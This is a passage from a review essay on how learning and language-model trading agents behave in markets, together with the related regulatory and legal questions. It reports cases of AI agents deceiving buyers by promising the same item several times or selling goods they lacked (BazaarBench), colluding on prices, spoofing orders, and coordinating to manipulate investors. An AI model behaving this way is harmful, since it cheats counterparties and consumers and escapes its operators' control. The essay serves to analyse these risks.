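Other researchers have trained models to bargain in words. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) rewards a model for its share of the gains from a deal. Because successful negotiations are rare early in training, it also rewards the model for sending valid commands. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and Xiao (2026) report that a seller trained on economic results learned to open with high prices and search for buyers who would pay more.

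Such training can make a trader more profitable by making it more selective. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a trained seller with 30 billion parameters sold 64.7 percent of its items, while the much more general GPT-5.4 sold 78.1 percent. Yet the trained seller scored higher on the study's measure of captured gains, 0.425 to 0.315. But a refused deal can be a lost gain for the market as a whole, and a market full of such traders might stall as GPT-5.4's order book did. These studies don't test that, because none of them trains language models in an order book.

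### Marketplaces without an order book

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger market, simulated by Microsoft, in which language models search for goods and negotiate. It has up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. When the search returned the three most suitable businesses, the best models of the time came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers.

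The agents did worse with ordinary search and more results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. In 60 to 100 percent of cases, agents chose the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a later one.

These shopping assistants accepted offers too quickly, whereas GPT-5.4 in Smith's market waited too long. The difference may come from the task, since a shopping assistant mainly has to satisfy a request, while Smith's traders have to maximise profit. An order book prevents part of the problem because it fills the best-priced order first, even if that order arrived last.

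It also prevents traders from selling the same unit twice, as long as both sides of a trade execute together. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated second-hand market without this protection, where accepting an offer didn't reserve the item. A hundred agents traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then let five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each control 20 of the agents for another week.

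All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. Transaction targets and deadlines raised the number of agreed deals from 1,457 to 1,921, but also made every model overpromise more often. When agents were instructed to exploit others, the share of sellers' deals that went through with missing or misdescribed items rose from 15 to 33 percent. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling goods the sellers never had. Counting completed trades would therefore overstate how well these markets worked.

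In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents representing 69 employees traded real goods by negotiating on the company's messaging system. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, which the employees then honoured. In parallel markets whose deals were not carried out, some people had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

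Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices or its chance of a sale, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had requested. By contrast, the chief executive's message in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment had a large effect, perhaps because it changed the sellers' goals and not just how they should negotiate. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger agent.

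## What real markets show and how far the experiments carry over

Programs have made markets on exchanges for years, but a program can trade automatically without learning. One that follows Avellaneda and Stoikov's formulas, for example, could quote all day without changing its strategy. Real markets therefore provide plenty of evidence about automation but much less about learning. Secrecy adds to the problem, because researchers can rarely find out what pricing technology a firm uses or when it adopted new software, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*.

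### What exchanges, firms and consumers use

One well-documented use of reinforcement learning is by an exchange rather than a trader. Nasdaq (2023) announced that the SEC had approved a new version of its midpoint extended life order, or M-ELO. M-ELO is for long-term investors, who trade with each other only after both sides have waited a short time. The wait had been fixed at 10 milliseconds since 2020. *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven order type* reports that the new version uses reinforcement learning to monitor the market.

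Suppose the mid-price is $10.00 and is about to fall to $9.98. A fast trader who sees this coming would like to sell to a slower investor at $10.00, which would cost the investor 2 cents per share. If the trade has to wait, the mid-price may fall before the trade executes. But a longer wait also delays trades that don't exploit slower investors, so the best length depends on how quickly prices are moving.

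According to Markets Media's *Nasdaq files for its first AI based order type*, Nasdaq found that shorter waits could give investors results at least as good as longer ones, except when prices were especially volatile. It measured results by mark-outs, which track how the price moves after a trade. The filing documents what the software was meant to do, but the claim that investors would do better comes from the company selling the order type. The software doesn't choose prices or hold stock, so its success wouldn't be evidence that learning traders make good markets.

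The best recent evidence on trading firms is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set limits at 46 percent of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22 percent, and had broad autonomy at only 2 percent.

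About 100 firms completed the full survey, so 2 percent is about two firms. That figure and the following ones come from 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Fewer than one firm in ten expected to let agents execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. The survey relies on firms' own reports, and its questions about agents don't measure how many firms use conventional trading programs.

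Other accounts suggest that firms are cautious. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. Human traders interviewed by St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, expected to keep their jobs for a while because agents might go rogue and clients value human relationships. Traders have an obvious interest in believing this, but the survey results are consistent with it.

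Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both from 2026, can buy things on a user's behalf, but Breeden said that consumers had so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the purchases themselves. An agent that buys at a shop's posted price doesn't have to decide when to post a bid or cross the spread, so its success would be little evidence of how well agents trade in an order book. Lejmi's prediction-market agents did trade in an order book, but only in a replay of past orders.

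### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Field evidence that algorithms can weaken competition comes from petrol stations, which post a selling price and have no order book. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station sets prices. For example, a station might change its price four times a day for two years and then start changing it nine times a day. A new manager could also cause that, so they looked for breaks in several measures of pricing behaviour within about four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations had such breaks, most of them in mid-2017, when the software was spreading.

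Comparing adopters directly with other stations could still mislead. If a nearby competitor closes, a station might raise its margin and buy new software at the same time, even though the software didn't cause the increase. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A headquarters decision makes each station more likely to use the software, but usually has little to do with that station's local competitors. The method would fail if headquarters changed something else at the same time, such as its national pricing policy.

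Assad and colleagues found in the 2021 version of their paper that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In the 2020 version, they found that in markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28 percent when both did. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 8 cents per litre to about 10.2 cents.

This pattern makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, and so should a single adopter in a two-station market. The increase seems to depend on how two programs respond to each other.

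The programs may not have learned to collude, because a fixed rule can discourage competition without any learning. Suppose one station cuts its price by 2 cents and its competitor's software is programmed to match any cut within five minutes. The first station gains customers for only five minutes, so it soon has no reason to cut prices. To tell whether the software learned this behavior or follows a fixed rule, researchers would need to see the software or test how it responds to a price cut.

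Market power is also easier to measure at petrol stations than in order books. The wholesale price is known, so a higher margin is fairly clear evidence of weaker competition. A 28 percent increase in a market maker's spread, by contrast, could just mean that the market had become more volatile.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated market makers help other traders only while they keep quoting. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US futures and share prices fell sharply within minutes. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent months examining the trading records.

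WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises their explanation. A trader wanted to protect a share position by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the trader's program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the minute before. It ignored both the price and how long the sale was taking. The sale took about 20 minutes.

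A program that limits its sales to 9 percent of volume can sell 75,000 contracts only if about 833,000 trade in total, or almost 42,000 per minute over 20 minutes. This rule is dangerous because volume can rise when demand doesn't. If 40,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then start passing the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 7,200, although no new buyers want to hold them.

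Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that no single culprit caused the crash. Before the sale of more than $4 billion in contracts began, bad economic news from Europe had already made markets volatile, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. Arbitrageurs then spread the disruption from the futures market to other venues.

The regulators' report also covers how major participants withdrew and liquidity disappeared, according to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*. Withdrawal can produce absurd prices even without much selling. If the best bid is $40 and market makers cancel every bid above $30, the next trader willing to sell at any price gets $30, even though the order book has matched the orders correctly.

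The official account of the crash is good evidence about what happened, because the regulators could examine individual orders. But the selling program followed a fixed rule, so the crash isn't evidence about how learning agents behave. One event also can't show how often automated market makers withdraw, or whether human market makers would have stayed.

Learning wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. A market maker rewarded only for its own profit has no reason to keep quoting at a loss for the sake of the market. Mohl and colleagues' agents mostly stopped trading when they couldn't make money. That is a disappointing result for one simulated agent, but customers in a real market might find that all the market makers had stopped at once.

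### What regulators worry about

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI trading over the past year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By March 2026, the Financial Policy Committee expected risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI. It also requested more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

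Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents show how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

Collusion is only one of the concerns. Hall also warned in November 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Breeden was mainly concerned that trading agents might all respond in the same way to the same event.

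Similar traders are more likely to sell heavily on the same day. Suppose ten traders each sell heavily on one day in ten. If they decide independently, at least five of them sell on the same day only about once in 600 days. If they are identical and see the same information, all ten sell together on one day in ten. Each trader sells equally often in both cases, so a firm that tests only its own trader would not notice the problem.

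Firms may become more alike because they buy technology from the same suppliers. In the British survey, third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships firms reported. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth. One faulty update from a shared cloud supplier could disrupt many firms, although sharing a supplier doesn't make their trading strategies similar.

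Traders can also behave alike without AI. The Bank's November report describes hedge funds that borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies in several government bond markets. Market intelligence suggested that the funds had helped push up French bond yields when they reduced their positions. Any study of herding by AI agents therefore needs to compare them with other traders.

*Project Logos* should provide one. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched it in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. According to the project outline, the researchers plan to compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and test interventions. Because the agents manage portfolios, the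 results may reveal more about herding than about spreads.

The Bank also rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank was already running simulations and analysing scenarios. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, including management oversight, testing and incident management. These are sensible controls for a single firm, but they may not reveal a problem that appears only when many firms' agents interact.

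Emergency controls have a similar weakness. Hall recommended in 2024 that trading algorithms have stop limits and a kill switch that a person can use. These protect a firm from its own algorithm, but if ten market makers all stop after similar losses, they could empty the order book. Breeden suggested exploring controls that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, which would at least keep sellers from trading when the book has no buyers.

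### Laws about agreements and intentions

Under competition law, collusion is usually illegal only if it involves some kind of agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Firms generally don't break these rules just by watching each other's prices and responding independently, even if customers end up paying more.

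If the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment were real firms, regulators could act against them relatively easily, because the sellers sent each other messages about keeping prices up. The programs that Calvano and colleagues trained would be much harder to act against, because they punished price cuts without communicating. Colliard and colleagues' market makers didn't even have a strategy toward each other. Customers pay too much in all three cases, but only the sellers' messages in the first are obvious evidence of an agreement.

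Firms may also coordinate through shared software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a supplier acts as a hub for the firms that use its product. If the supplier told each customer that competitors would follow the same pricing strategy, a regulator could look for an agreement in contracts and sales messages. The regulator would have less to look for if each firm trained its own algorithm in private.

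In November 2026, Singapore's competition authority warned, among other concerns, that AI systems could learn to coordinate prices with competitors, according to Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026). The warning doesn't settle whether such coordination would be illegal.

The intent requirement causes similar difficulties in manipulation cases. The US Commodity Exchange Act describes spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Prosecutors can look for evidence of a human trader's intent in messages or order patterns. But Byrd's agent learned to spoof when rewarded only for profit, so perhaps no person intended to mislead anyone.

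Market-abuse rules in the EU and the UK also cover orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore act without proving why the trader placed an order. This suits learning algorithms better than a test of intent, though the regulator still has to distinguish a misleading order from an honest one that the trader later cancelled.

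Hall would hold the human manager responsible. His 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, was about how firms' use of AI models could create risks to financial stability. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his argument that a manager who chooses a complex trading engine over a simpler one is responsible for any problem that the difference causes. If a fixed quoting formula wouldn't have spoofed and the learned strategy did, the manager can't blame the algorithm. Hall was giving a personal view, not describing existing law. Under his proposal, managers would answer for harmful conduct, but regulators would still have to decide which conduct counts as harmful.

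Consumer agents raise more ordinary questions about who pays for a mistake. In DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), four British regulators explain how existing rules apply to such agents, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considers liability and compensation unresolved. A firm may first have to establish which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Breeden doubts that requiring a person to approve every action will be realistic.

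### How real conditions differ from the simulations

Competition is one reason to expect learning traders to improve markets. If one algorithm quotes too wide a spread, another can profit by quoting a narrower one, and better algorithms should find such opportunities sooner. Onger and Foscari's theoretical result supports this for some kinds of learner. Nasdaq also expects its order type to reduce the effect of trades on prices and give investors better results.

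Others expect more capable algorithms to find new ways to exploit people. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Dou and Goldstein on AI speculators that could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy after prices rise. Suppose the speculators push a share's price from $100 to $102, and the investors then push it to $106. The speculators can sell to them at a profit, although nothing about the company has changed. Competition wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because all the speculators gain from the rise.

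Which view is right probably depends on the market, and the simulations differ from real markets in several important ways, including the number of traders. Most experiments on collusion have only a few learners, and Colliard and colleagues found that spreads narrowed as they added more. In the German petrol markets with two stations, margins rose only when both adopted the software. If each firm independently has an even chance of adopting an algorithm, both firms in a two-firm market adopt it a quarter of the time, while all ten firms in a ten-firm market do so about one time in a thousand. A popular supplier would make it much more likely that they all adopt.

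Training time is a bigger obstacle to learning in a live market. Colliard and colleagues' market makers learned from a million clients. At one client per second, that many clients would take 43 trading days of six and a half hours to arrive. In a bond market with 20 requests a day, they would take about 200 years. The market makers also made roughly 12,500 random quotes while learning, which few firms would permit with real money.

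Firms would therefore probably do most of the training in simulators. This makes two algorithms less likely to slowly learn to collude on a real exchange. But an algorithm could arrive with habits it learned from copies of itself, such as quoting wide spreads. It would have little chance to unlearn them, because further exploration is expensive. Markets also change, so an algorithm may never face the same conditions long enough to correct its estimates.

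The simulations usually exaggerate how similar traders are. Researchers often train several copies of one algorithm with the same settings, while real trading firms compete partly by building different algorithms. Language models may reduce this variety among firms. If many firms use the same model, they could share a habit such as moving orders one cent at a time, as Struski and colleagues' traders did. The survey figures on suppliers make this plausible, but they don't measure how similarly firms trade.

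People are also mostly missing from the experiments with learning agents. A real customer who notices a wide spread may wait, negotiate or go to another venue. The people who run an algorithm can also change its goal or switch it off. But the IBM experiments with people and programs showed that the presence of people doesn't guarantee better prices. The first real markets with learning agents will probably also mix people and programs.

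Entry by new market makers is perhaps the strongest reason to doubt that wide spreads would last. In Colliard and colleagues' market, a newcomer that asked $4.90 would take almost all of the profit that two learners make at $5. It wouldn't need to learn, because it could follow a simple rule of undercutting the best price by 10 cents until the profit ran out. Learners that punish undercutting could make entry less attractive, but they would lose money or earn little while doing so.

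New competitors can enter some markets more easily than others. A new petrol station needs land and a building, so existing stations can keep high margins for years. A trading firm that already has fast connections and capital can start quoting another share much more easily. But entry may not help during a crash, when a newcomer would face the same losses that led existing market makers to withdraw.

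Exchange rules, such as the tick size, can also change the result. Colliard and colleagues' learners benefited from smaller ticks only when they explored more, and an exchange that reduces its tick can't make firms add that exploration to their algorithms.

A batch auction is a call market that repeats at short intervals, so a trader can't profit just by being a few milliseconds faster. It might also help traders that are bad at deciding when to cross the spread, as the call market helped most of the language models in Chupilkin's experiment. But batching doesn't by itself prevent collusion, since the sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' study tried to coordinate their prices in such an auction.
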